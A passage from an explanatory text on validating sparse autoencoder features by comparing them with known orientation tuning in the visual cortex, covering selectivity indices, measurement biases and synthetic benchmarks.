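# Checking learned features against known neural tuning

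## Learned features, tuning curves and the meaning of ground truth

Unsupervised feature learning methods take many activity patterns, from a brain or an artificial neural network, and find a set of parts that add up to those patterns, without anyone specifying the parts in advance. Each part, which is a unit or direction that the method returns, is called a learned feature. Language model researchers use these methods because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope each feature will represent only one, such as a topic or the first letter of a word.

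The method returns features whatever data it is given. A user who asks for 16,000 features gets 16,000, and nothing in the output separates those that reflect something in the network from those that only improved the numerical fit. For a language model, there is usually no outside measurement that would settle which are which. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the substitutes researchers use: they read the inputs that activate a feature most, have a second language model score a description of it, alter the feature and watch the output, or correlate it with labels. None of these methods measures what fraction of the reported features are genuine. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when training is repeated from a different random starting point.

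One way to check a feature-learning method is to run it where part of the answer is already known. The visual cortex is the natural place, because physiologists have been measuring what its cells respond to for more than sixty years, mostly without using feature-learning methods.

### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding begins with a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. These might be the activations of one layer of a network on one input, the activity of $d$ recorded neurons at one moment, or the brightness of $d$ pixels. The aim is to write

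$$h \approx Dz, \qquad \text{with } \|z\|_0 \text{ small.}$$

$D$ is the dictionary, a matrix whose $m$ columns are directions in the $d$-dimensional space of activity. The code $z$ holds one coefficient for each column, and $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients. Usually $m$ is larger than $d$, because many researchers suspect that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. In general, infinitely many codes then rebuild $h$ exactly, and requiring few non-zero coefficients selects one of them.

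Older algorithms search for a new $z$ for every $h$, which is too slow for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a shortcut, an encoder that computes the code in one step as $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$. Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is a matrix of weights, $b_{\text{in}}$ a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ typically a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard form, which Barez and colleagues set out, training adjusts encoder and dictionary together to minimise

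$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activity and its reconstruction. The second term, $\|z\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss uses this sum instead of the number of nonzero coefficients, $\|z\|_0$, because that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. However, the network could lower the penalty without making the coefficients sparser by shrinking them all and lengthening the dictionary columns to compensate. Fixing each column's length at one prevents this. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input, sets the rest to zero, and minimises the reconstruction error without a penalty.

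Neither version has a term that measures whether the columns of $D$ are correct. Suppose the activity did arise from a true dictionary, $h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. The problem is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to the order and scale of the entries. For classical dictionary learning, there are proofs that this happens when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular, a condition that Barez and colleagues think language models probably violate. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, from both theory and experiments on artificial data, that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee in general that the learned features are the true ones, so they have to be checked.

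### What Hubel and Wiesel found

Visual signals travel from the retina through a relay station, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the V1 of cats. Physiologists already knew that a retinal cell responds to light in one small, round patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and that the centre and surround of this patch have opposite effects on the cell. The cell responds most strongly to a spot of light that just fills the centre.

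*Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel's Nobel lecture (1981), describes about a month of failure in which spots evoked almost no response from cortical cells. Then, during one unusually stable recording, a cell gave vague responses at best for three or four hours before it began firing rapidly as Hubel and Wiesel slid a glass plate with a black dot on it into their projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

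They spent months worrying that they had found an optical fault. What ought to have settled it, Hubel thought later, was that a single pass of the electrode met several cells in a row with different best orientations. (A flaw in the optics would presumably have favoured the same angle in all of them.)

Hubel and Wiesel gave the full account in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They anaesthetised forty cats, paralysed them to keep the eyes still, and placed them 1.5 metres from a screen. They projected spots, slits, edges and bars while recording from one cell at a time with a tungsten microelectrode, and drew each cell's receptive field on paper. Of the 303 cells they classified, 233 had fields with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side along straight boundaries, often a narrow strip with a flank of the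 opposite kind on either side. The effects of light within one region added up, but they cancelled when light fell on both kinds of region, and the map could be used to roughly predict the response to any shape. Hubel and Wiesel called these cells simple. A typical simple cell responded best to a slit of light that covered the excitatory strip and touched neither flank. Rotating the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

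The other 70 cells were complex. They also needed a line or edge at a particular angle, but it could fall anywhere within the field, and a map made with small spots did not predict their responses. One such cell fired to a horizontal strip of black tape at any height in a field five degrees across, but did not respond if the tape was tipped by more than 10 degrees. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell could get its strip by adding up input from geniculate cells whose round fields lie along a line, and that a complex cell could get its tolerance of position by adding up input from simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. In 1981 Hubel still described the exact connections as unknown.

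A tuning curve plots a cell's average response against the angle of the line, and it peaks at the preferred orientation. Tuning curves can be plotted for any stimulus variable, such as the speed of a moving bar, and later physiologists replaced the drawings on paper with numerical indices of how sharp the peak is. Orientation tuning is a good standard for comparison because it is stable. Hubel and Wiesel followed some cells for up to nine hours without seeing the preferred angle change. In cells that either eye could drive, the preferred angle was the same for both eyes. Deeper anaesthesia weakened the responses, but a cell still required a particular angle as long as it responded at all. A reference property is a property like this one, measured independently of the learned features and then used as ground truth for them.

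### Three comparisons that look alike

Papers that compare learned features with the visual cortex do at least three different things, and a match means something different in each.

Some researchers apply sparse coding to photographs, where $h$ is a small patch of pixels. They train without neural data, then compare the columns of $D$ with the receptive fields of real cells. Bruno Olshausen and David Field made this comparison famous in 1996, when their learned patches resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Such a match is evidence for the theory that V1 represents natural scenes with few active units. It is much weaker evidence that the method can find the features hidden in a network's activity, because the method was not applied to any network's activity.

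Others apply the method to the neurons themselves, or to a model trained on recordings of them. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on an internal layer of POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. They chose this model partly because the primary visual cortex (V1) is well understood. A match here means that the SAE has isolated a variable that physiologists already know the neurons encode. This is close to what we want an SAE to do in a language model, where the variables are unknown.

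POYO+ takes in neural activity and decodes what the mouse was seeing or doing. A digital twin does the reverse. It is a neural network trained to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to arbitrary stimuli, including pictures no animal has seen. Experimenters can therefore use a digital twin to measure the tuning curve of a learned feature much as Hubel and Wiesel measured that of a cell, whereas with a decoder like POYO+ they are limited to the recorded trials. POYO+ was also trained to predict stimulus orientation, among other things, so it would be unsurprising to find orientation somewhere in its layers, but whether the SAE isolates it is still an open question.

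The third kind of study uses no brain data. *IRIS* (2026) tests which units in vision transformers, a type of artificial network for processing images, are selective for orientation. It trains a standard SAE with the $\|z\|_1$ penalty on each model's activations, because the raw coordinates may mix orientation with other attributes. Photographs contain some orientations more often than others, so it first rotates the training images by a random angle. The stimuli and vocabulary come from physiology, but a vision transformer need not process edges as a cat does. A feature with a clean orientation peak shows that the network represents orientation and that the SAE found it. If no such feature appears, the SAE may have missed it, or there may have been nothing to find.

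### The logic of a positive control

When a laboratory tests a batch of blood samples for a virus, it includes a positive control, which is a sample to which a technician has added the virus. If the control comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the whole batch. If it comes back positive, the laboratory knows that the test can detect the virus, though any other positive result may still be false.

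Orientation tuning in V1 serves the same purpose as the added virus. If a feature-learning method is given activity from cells that respond strongly to orientation and returns no orientation-tuned features, the method is suspect, and we should hesitate to trust the features it finds in a language model. A method that does return orientation-tuned features has passed a necessary test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, and a method may pass easily for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

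Even a failure counts against the method only if the signal was in the sample. The recordings might be too noisy, or the model might have discarded the variable before the layer under study. A supervised decoder, which learns from labelled examples, can rule out these explanations. In the study by Freeman and colleagues, the gratings drifted in one of eight directions, so a guess would be right 12.5% of the time. POYO+ without an SAE was right about 45% of the time, which shows that the information was present.

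### Data with a complete answer key

One can also build a system with known features by running the sparse coding equation forwards. This means drawing a dictionary of random directions, activating a few at a time and adding them up, then training the SAE on the sums without giving it the dictionary. An early test at the company Conjecture used twice as many features as dimensions, with some features more frequent than others and some that tended to fire together. The researchers scored the result by finding the learned direction closest in angle to each true direction and averaging the cosines of those angles. A plain autoencoder with the $\|z\|_1$ penalty recovered the true features well over an almost tenfold range of $\lambda$. When the penalty was too low, it could reconstruct the data accurately and still miss the features.

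In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test and got much worse results. They placed 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension where the earlier test had 2, and kept about 20 active at a time. They helped the SAEs by setting the dictionary size and the target number of active units to the true values. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost no features; one of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were common and most were rare, as one expects in practice, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction scores gave no reason to prefer one to another. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the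 more common features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The data include correlations between features and hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if its general parent does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" because the data are built to satisfy the SAE assumption that activity is a sum of fixed directions. A design that fails here is therefore unlikely to work in a real model. No design they tried was perfect. One, which picks its active units one after another, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions and did not learn the true features.

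All the true features in synthetic data are known, so one can count both the features a method missed and the learned features that correspond to nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the quality of an SAE can be computed against the truth only in synthetic models. The weakness of synthetic data is that people design it to fit the assumptions SAEs make. The cat's cortex was not designed that way, so a method that finds orientation there has coped with noise, nonlinear responses and other complications of real tissue.

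But the list of known tuning properties is incomplete, so it is better for catching missed features than false ones. Physiologists can say that orientation is in the activity, so a method that misses it has made an error. A learned feature that matches nothing on the list, however, may be either an artefact or a property that no one has looked for. Some entries on the list are also less certain than others. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving lines and without a full map, and they warned that some of these might have proved complex on closer study. They also wrote in 1962 that the simple and complex types accounted for every cell they had recorded in the visual cortex. By 1981 Hubel estimated that perhaps 10 to 20% of the cells in V1 respond best to a line of limited length and lose their response as the line grows longer. If an unsupervised method had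 found a feature like that in 1962, it would have matched no known property, and strict scoring would have counted it as an error.

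## Measuring orientation tuning, and the errors in the measurement

Comparing a learned feature with a neuron requires a measure of how sharply each is tuned. Different laboratories can report quite different values for the same neuron, partly because their experiments differ and partly because they use different formulas.

### From gratings to a tuning curve

Physiologists now measure orientation tuning mostly with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A drifting grating moves steadily at right angles to its bars. A static grating appears briefly with its bars in one position, called the phase, and the experimenter has to try several phases. The experimenter also chooses the contrast, the spatial frequency (light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field) and, for a drifting grating, the temporal frequency (cycles passing a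 point each second).

Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, chose these settings separately for each cell. They recorded from one neuron at a time in anaesthetised macaques and covered the eye that drove the cell less well. They found the spatial and temporal frequencies that gave the strongest response, and fitted a circular window to the cell's receptive field. After that, they measured the tuning curve, usually in steps of 15 or 20 degrees, and averaged the firing rate over four seconds at each step.

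Experimenters can't tailor the grating to each cell when they record hundreds of cells at once, because no single grating suits them all. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, which runs a large public survey of the mouse visual cortex, shows every animal the same set of gratings. According to *Population coupling predicts the plasticity of stimulus responses in cortical circuits*, the drifting gratings move in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. Each appears for two seconds, about 15 times, with blank screens in between to measure the cell's activity without a stimulus.

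Researchers average each cell's response over the repeated trials. Many then subtract the response to the blank screen and average the responses to opposite directions of drift, which share an orientation. This gives a tuning curve with a few points, and a smooth curve fitted to them can estimate the responses in between.

### The indices and what each leaves out

The most common index, the orientation selectivity index (OSI), uses two points of the curve:

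$$\text{OSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{orth}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{orth}}}.$$

$R_{\text{pref}}$ is the response at the preferred orientation and $R_{\text{orth}}$ is the response 90 degrees away. The OSI divides the difference between them by their sum, but Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, warn that some papers divide by $R_{\text{pref}}$ alone, which they call the OI. A cell that fires twice as fast at its preferred orientation as at the orthogonal one has an OSI of 0.33 and an OI of 0.5. Neither index uses the responses at other angles. A unit that responds equally at 0, 45 and 135 degrees and not at all at 90 can therefore get the maximum OSI of 1, although it responds to three of the four orientations.

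The direction selectivity index (DSI) has the same form, with the response to the opposite direction of drift in place of the orthogonal one:

$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{null}}}.$$

A cell can have an OSI of 1 and a DSI of 0 if it fires equally whether a vertical bar moves left or right. The DSI requires movement, so it does not apply to a feature from a network that processes single still images.

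The global index uses every point on the curve:

$$\text{gOSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k R(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k R(\theta_k)} = 1 - \text{circular variance}.$$

The gOSI represents each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose angle is twice the orientation. Doubling the angle makes 0 and 180 degrees, which are the same orientation, point the same way, and makes equal responses to perpendicular orientations cancel. The gOSI is the length of the summed arrows divided by the total response. The unit above that responds at three of the four orientations has a gOSI of only 0.33. But a unit that responds equally to horizontal and vertical lines, and to nothing in between, has a gOSI of zero, however sharp its two peaks are. A feature for crosses or right-angled corners might respond this way, and only the full tuning curve would reveal it.

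Bandwidth measures the sharpness of the peak. A common method is to fit a von Mises function, which is a bell curve that wraps around a circle:

$$R(\theta) = b + A\exp\!\big(\kappa[\cos 2(\theta - \theta_{\text{pref}}) - 1]\big), \qquad \text{half-width} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the floor of the curve, $A$ is the height of the peak above the floor, and $\kappa$ is the sharpness of the peak. The half-width is the angle at which the response has fallen halfway from the peak to the floor. A half-width exists only if $\kappa$ is at least $(\ln 2)/2$, because a flatter curve never falls that far. *IRIS* uses this formula but puts the limit at $\ln 2$, twice the correct value, and assigns 90 degrees to anything below it. If its code matches its text, a unit with a true half-width of 50 degrees appears in its results as 90.

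Bandwidth does not reflect how strongly a unit responds at angles far from its peak. A unit with a Gaussian peak, a half-width of 15 degrees and no response elsewhere has a gOSI of 0.91. Adding a constant response a fifth as high as the peak at every angle leaves the half-width at 15 degrees but lowers the gOSI to 0.43. Ringach and colleagues found many pairs of real neurons with nearly identical peaks but very different responses at the orthogonal angle. They argue that different mechanisms probably control the two quantities, so reporting one does not make the other redundant.

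The F1/F0 ratio concerns the distinction between simple and complex cells. It comes from the firing rate $r(t)$ while a grating drifts past at $f$ cycles per second, over a whole number of cycles lasting $T$ seconds:

$$F_0 = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T r(t)\,dt, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{T}\left|\int_0^T r(t)\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\,dt\right|.$$

$F_0$ is the mean rate and $F_1$ is the size of the fluctuation in step with the passing bars. A complex cell fires steadily while the grating drifts, so its ratio $F_1/F_0$ is near 0. A simple cell fires when the light bars cover its excitatory strip and stops when they move on. If its firing follows the positive half of a sine wave, the ratio is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. With static gratings, the same calculation is done across phases instead of time. Physiologists usually classify cells with ratios above 1 as simple and those with ratios below 1 as complex, but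 this division may be artificial. The ratios of the 308 cells in the macaque study formed two clusters, but Ringach and colleagues did not sort the cells into types, because earlier modelling had shown that two clusters can appear even when the underlying properties vary continuously. Spontaneous firing also lowers the ratio, because it adds to $F_0$ but not to $F_1$.

### Baselines and negative activations

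Subtracting the minimum response from a tuning curve can greatly increase both the gOSI and the OSI. A unit whose response to orientation $\theta$ is $100 + \cos 2\theta$ varies only from 99 to 101. In the numerator of its gOSI, the constant part cancels, since equally spaced vectors of equal length sum to zero, and the cosine contributes $N/2$ for $N$ orientations. The denominator is $100N$, so the gOSI is 0.005. Subtracting the minimum changes the curve to $1 + \cos 2\theta$. The numerator is still $N/2$, but the denominator falls to $N$, so the gOSI rises to 0.5. The OSI rises from 0.01 to 1.

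After the subtraction, the size of the modulation has no effect on the gOSI. A unit whose response varied by a ten-thousandth of its mean would also have a gOSI of 0.5.

Zero means no spikes for any neuron, but laboratories differ on whether to measure responses from zero or from the cell's spontaneous firing rate. Ringach and colleagues kept the spontaneous firing in, because they wanted to know how much orientation changes a cell's total output. *Enhancement and contextual modulation of visuospatial processing by thalamocollicular projections* subtracts it first, as many recent papers do. If a cell fires 10 spikes per second spontaneously, 30 at its preferred orientation and 15 at the orthogonal one, its OSI is 0.33 with the spontaneous firing included and 0.6 with it subtracted. Subtraction can also push the index above 1 when the orthogonal grating suppresses the cell below its spontaneous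 rate. Such suppression is common, since of the 246 macaque cells that fired at all either spontaneously or to the orthogonal grating, 146 fired less to that grating than to a blank screen.

The activations of an artificial network can be negative, and then the choice matters even more. The gOSI assumes that every arrow has a positive length, so researchers have to rectify the curve somehow. These are the gOSI values that two units get under different treatments, for closely spaced orientations:

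| Treatment of the curve | $100 + \cos 2\theta$ | $\cos 2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | undefined (division by zero) |
| Subtract the minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set negative values to zero | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| Take absolute values | 0.005 | 0 |

The second unit can appear anywhere from completely untuned to sharply tuned, depending on how the code handles negative responses, which a paper may not mention. Taking absolute values gives a selectivity of zero because the strong negative response at 90 degrees becomes a second peak that cancels the first.

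*IRIS* subtracts the minimum from each tuning curve because activations may be negative. But it has already combined the four phases of each grating by squaring the responses, averaging them and taking the square root, so the curves cannot be negative and the subtraction only removes the baseline. As a result, a unit that varies by 1% gets the same gOSI as one that switches fully on and off, and would also pass the study's shuffling test. The 1% variation may well be real, since the network gives the same output every time. Removing the baseline seems especially hard to justify for the latents of a standard SAE, where zero means that the feature is absent. Squaring also removes the sign, so a raw coordinate that drops sharply for vertical gratings looks the same as one that rises.

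### How many angles are enough

Opposite directions of drift share an orientation, so eight directions 45 degrees apart test only the orientations 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. A unit with a Gaussian tuning curve, no baseline and a half-width of 15 degrees gives $2^{-(\Delta/15)^2}$ of its maximum response at a distance of $\Delta$ degrees from its peak. If the peak is at 22.5 degrees, midway between two tested orientations, the unit gives $2^{-2.25}$, or about 21%, of its maximum response at each of those two and practically none at the others.

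When the unit's peak falls midway between two tested orientations, the experimenter sees two equal, weak responses and may discard the unit for responding too little. If the experimenter keeps it, its gOSI is 0.71. An identical unit whose peak fell on a tested orientation would get 0.996, and the complete curve gives 0.91. The OSI is 1 in both positions only because the unit has no baseline. With a constant response at 10% of the peak, the OSI is 0.82 when the peak falls on a tested orientation and 0.49 when it falls midway.

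Four points cannot determine the width of the curve either. Mazurek and colleagues found that ordinary least-squares fitting often goes wrong on such data. It may fit a very narrow peak through two points, or put the peak far above any response the cell gave. They therefore forbid any Gaussian whose standard deviation is less than half the step between angles, limit the height of the peak, and start the search from several widths. With 45-degree steps, the limit on standard deviation allows no half-width below about 26 degrees, so the fitted curve for the 15-degree unit would be much too broad.

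Their simulations suggest that a good estimate of direction selectivity needs at least eight trials with 45-degree steps, or four trials with 22.5-degree steps. For fitted widths and preferred angles, they suggest six to eight trials with 22.5-degree steps. They do not report a width or preferred angle for a cell that fails a test for tuning. Studies vary widely in how many directions they use. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* used 36 directions, while *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* moved bars in eight.

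### Why noise makes cells look selective

A neuron's response to the same grating varies from trial to trial, so even a cell with no orientation preference will have average responses that differ slightly by chance. The analysis uses the largest average as the preferred response. The orthogonal response isn't chosen for its size, so it is smaller on average, and the index comes out positive even though its true value is zero.

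Mazurek and colleagues simulated the problem because the true tuning can be known only in a simulation. One model cell had a true OI of 0.77. With ten trials per direction and random noise of 5 spikes per second on each trial, its measured OI was 0.83, which is close enough. A second cell had no orientation tuning, but the same procedure gave it an OI of 0.58. They then built 21 tuning curves with true OIs from 0 to 1 and simulated 100 experiments on each. When the true OI was zero, the measured OIs ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.5. A measured OI of 0.5 could have come from a cell with a true OI anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

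The gOSI did better, staying close to zero for the untuned cells, and a measured gOSI of 0.25 narrowed the true OI to between roughly 0.4 and 0.8. Using it also requires fewer cells. Detecting a difference between populations with true OIs of 0.5 and 0.6 at 95% confidence would take 9 or 43 cells per group with the gOSI, depending on the type of noise, compared with 16 or 100 with the OI. Mazurek and colleagues recommend the gOSI for measuring how selective a cell is, and fitted curves for measuring its preferred angle or tuning width. Tzvetanov (2016), in a commentary on *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, welcomed the criticism of the older indices and argued that papers should report the characteristics of the tuning curve first.

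The gOSI has an upward bias of its own, though, because the length of an arrow is never negative. For an untuned cell with mean response $M$, trial-to-trial standard deviation $s$, and $n$ trials at each of $N$ orientations, the expected value is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gOSI}] \approx \frac{s}{2M}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{nN}}.$$

The untuned cells in the simulation had a large $M$, 10 spikes per second. With $s = 5$, ten trials and eight orientations, the formula gives an expected gOSI of 0.05. If 8 of those 10 spikes were spontaneous and the experimenter subtracted them, $M$ would fall to 2 and the expected gOSI would rise to 0.25. Subtracting the minimum response is worse, because an untuned cell's denominator then contains only noise. Its gOSI would average about 0.4 with four orientations and about 0.07 with 36, regardless of the number of trials.

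The reassuring result for the gOSI holds for cells whose mean response is large enough and whose baseline has not been altered. Both conditions can fail in the calcium imaging data that people now use to train models of the cortex.

### Split-half reliability and the noise ceiling

An experimenter can estimate the noise by dividing the trials at random into two halves, computing a tuning curve from each, and correlating the two curves. This correlation, $r_{\text{half}}$, is the split-half reliability. It understates the reliability of the full data, because each half has only half the trials. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

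$$\rho = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}.$$

If the noise is independent from trial to trial, $\rho$ is the fraction of the variance in the measured curve that comes from the cell's true tuning. Even a model that reproduced the true tuning exactly would correlate with the measured curve at only $\sqrt{\rho}$ on average, a limit called the noise ceiling.

If the halves correlate at 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. A learned feature whose tuning curve correlates with the neuron's at 0.7 has then reached 86% of the ceiling, and much of the apparent mismatch is noise in the recording. Doubling the number of trials would raise $\rho$ to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.89. When $r_{\text{half}}$ is near zero, the correction becomes unstable, and dividing by a tiny ceiling can make a poor match look excellent. It is safer to exclude such cells and report how many there were.

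Splitting the trials also reduces the selection bias in the OSI. One can choose the preferred orientation from the first half of the trials and compute the index from the second, so that a response that is high by chance doesn't affect both. Neither use of the halves removes an error that repeats on every trial, such as a grating of the wrong spatial frequency or a constant background glow in the image.

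### Published distributions

The best documented distribution for macaques is still the one Ringach and colleagues measured in 308 V1 cells from 26 animals. The median circular variance was 0.61 (a gOSI of 0.39), and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range. In every cortical layer, at least a quarter of the cells had a gOSI below 0.35, and such cells usually respond to some extent at all orientations. Some cells do stop responding when the bar tilts by ten degrees, as in the textbook description, but they are far from typical.

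Ringach and colleagues measured a median half-bandwidth of 23.5 degrees. They followed an older convention and measured it where the response had fallen to 71% of the peak, rather than at half height. For a Gaussian curve without a baseline, this is equivalent to a half-width of about 33 degrees at half height.

They also compared their macaque neurons, which had a mean gOSI of 0.4, with neurons from other species. The mean was also 0.4 in ferrets, but in cats it was 0.3 in one sample of 248 neurons and about 0.45 in another of 350. The two cat samples differ more from each other than the ferrets do from the macaques.

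*Highly selective receptive fields in mouse visual cortex* (Niell and Stryker, 2008) is the usual reference for mice. Physiologists had largely neglected the mouse visual cortex because mice have poor eyesight and lack the orderly map of orientations that cats and monkeys have. Niell and Stryker recorded spikes from anaesthetised mice with arrays of silicon electrodes and found highly selective receptive fields. Selectivity varied with layer and cell type, and cells whose spike shape suggested they were inhibitory were generally less selective.

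Older studies often chose their cells by moving an electrode until something responded to a bar, which guarantees a selective sample. The Allen Institute's survey instead imaged whatever neurons were in view. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* reports a total of over 63,000 neurons, from six visual areas and four layers in awake mice. The institute sorted nearly 60,000 of them, from 243 animals, by how reliably they responded to gratings, small spots, photographs and films. The largest class responded reliably to none of these, and it was larger in the areas beyond V1.

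For a large share of mouse neurons, the standard experiment gives no usable tuning curve, so a check has no ground truth to match. Those neurons may still be involved in vision. When researchers showed mice patterns that flow past like grass past a running animal, most V1 neurons responded reliably, and to much finer detail than gratings had suggested.

### What shifts the numbers

Two-photon studies had consistently found that only about half the neurons in mouse V1 respond to gratings, compared with nearly all in cats and primates. *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity* (O'Herron, Levy and colleagues, 2020) found that depth explains part of this gap. From the upper part of layer 2 down to layer 4, the share of responsive neurons nearly doubled, to about the level in other species, while orientation selectivity decreased. An experiment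 that images only the upper layers will therefore report fewer responsive cells with sharper tuning. Selectivity also varies with depth in macaques, where *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* found it weakest in one sublayer that receives input from the thalamus.

In cats and monkeys, orientation tuning first appears in V1, but Scholl, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Orientation Selectivity in the Mammalian Visual Pathway*, found that some cells in the mouse's lateral geniculate nucleus already have it. An orientation feature from mouse V1 may therefore reflect tuning that was already present in V1's input.

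Orientation tuning differs between cell types within one patch of mouse cortex. *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* reports a mean orientation selectivity index (OSI) of 0.18 for 65 inhibitory neurons that contain the protein calretinin, and 0.25 for 173 of their neighbours. The OSI was above 0.33 in 11% of the calretinin neurons and 25% of the neighbours.

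Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found that a neuron's orientation selectivity changes with the spatial frequency of the grating, and attributed this to lopsided receptive fields. Ringach and colleagues used the frequency that drove each cell best. *IRIS* uses whichever of five frequencies gives each unit its highest gOSI. That maximum will tend to exceed the gOSI at the frequency that drives the unit best.

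Contrast can change the index even when the tuning stays the same, as it roughly does in cats. Suppose a cell fires 5 spikes per second spontaneously, a high-contrast grating at the preferred orientation adds 20, and the orthogonal grating adds nothing. Without subtracting the spontaneous rate, the OSI is 0.67, and it falls to 0.5 at a lower contrast where the preferred grating adds only 10 spikes per second. Subtracting the spontaneous rate gives an OSI of 1 at both contrasts, but the noise bias is larger at the lower contrast because the response is weaker.

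The effect of anaesthesia is harder to isolate. Anaesthesia weakens cortical responses and keeps the eyes still. Awake animals move their eyes, and the Allen Institute's mice could also run on a disc, and running changes how strongly V1 responds. In awake macaques, researchers who corrected for eye position found separate groups of neurons with high and low selectivity, whereas selectivity in the anaesthetised sample was spread nearly evenly. The studies differ in other ways too, so wakefulness may not explain the whole difference.

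Calcium imaging measures firing indirectly, through a fluorescent indicator that glows as calcium enters the neuron when it fires. Mazurek and colleagues describe the signal from an older dye as noisier than spike recordings, with a constant background that acts as a baseline in the index. If an indicator barely registers single spikes, weak responses away from the peak are lost and the tuning curve looks sharper than it is. The Allen Institute also recorded spikes from the same six areas with silicon probes, so researchers can compare the two methods directly.

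Each laboratory then decides which cells to count. Ringach and colleagues required at least 5 spikes per second above a threshold set by the spontaneous rate. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* required 3 spikes per second at the best grating, and kept 661 neurons from two monkeys. *Cortical direction selectivity increases from the input to the output layers* kept only recording sites whose response to a grating varied more than eight times as much as their response to a blank screen. A stricter rule removes cells whose high index is mostly noise, but it also removes real cells that respond weakly.

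The ground truth for orientation tuning is therefore a range of values that depends on the measurement protocol. *IRIS* marks half-widths from 15 to 40 degrees as typical of V1 and presents its own half-widths as directly comparable with the macaque data. But it measures the width at half the peak's height above the floor of the curve, while Ringach and colleagues measured it at 71% of the peak response, including the floor. A unit with a 20-degree peak on a high floor would count as sharply tuned by the first measure, but its response might never fall to the 71% level used in the second, and its bandwidth would then be defined as 180 degrees.

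## Matching a learned feature to a known property

To compare a learned feature with a neuron, researchers first measure the feature as though it were a neuron. They then need a rule for scoring the match, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Giving a feature a tuning curve

The network and the SAE stay frozen. Researchers feed the network images of gratings that vary in orientation, phase and spatial frequency, pass the activity of one layer through the SAE's encoder, and record each latent's coefficient. *IRIS* uses 36 orientations, 5 degrees apart. Other stimuli also work. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* plots tuning curves for units that respond where a finely patterned area of an image borders a coarse one.

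An image network computes each feature at many positions, so one grating produces a grid of activations. To get one number per orientation, we average over positions and phases, but this can make a tuned unit appear unresponsive. Suppose a unit's response to its preferred orientation follows the cosine of the phase. At four equally spaced phases it responds 1, 0, −1 and 0, which average to zero. Squaring the responses, averaging them and taking the square root gives 0.71. Setting negative responses to zero before averaging gives 0.25. Averaging over positions can also cancel responses, because the grating's bars fall differently at each position. *IRIS* averages over positions before squaring, so some of its raw coordinates may lose their tuning. A standard SAE's latents are never negative, so they can't cancel, but averaging them over phase still hides whether a feature resembles a simple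 cell or a complex one.

### What counts as a unit

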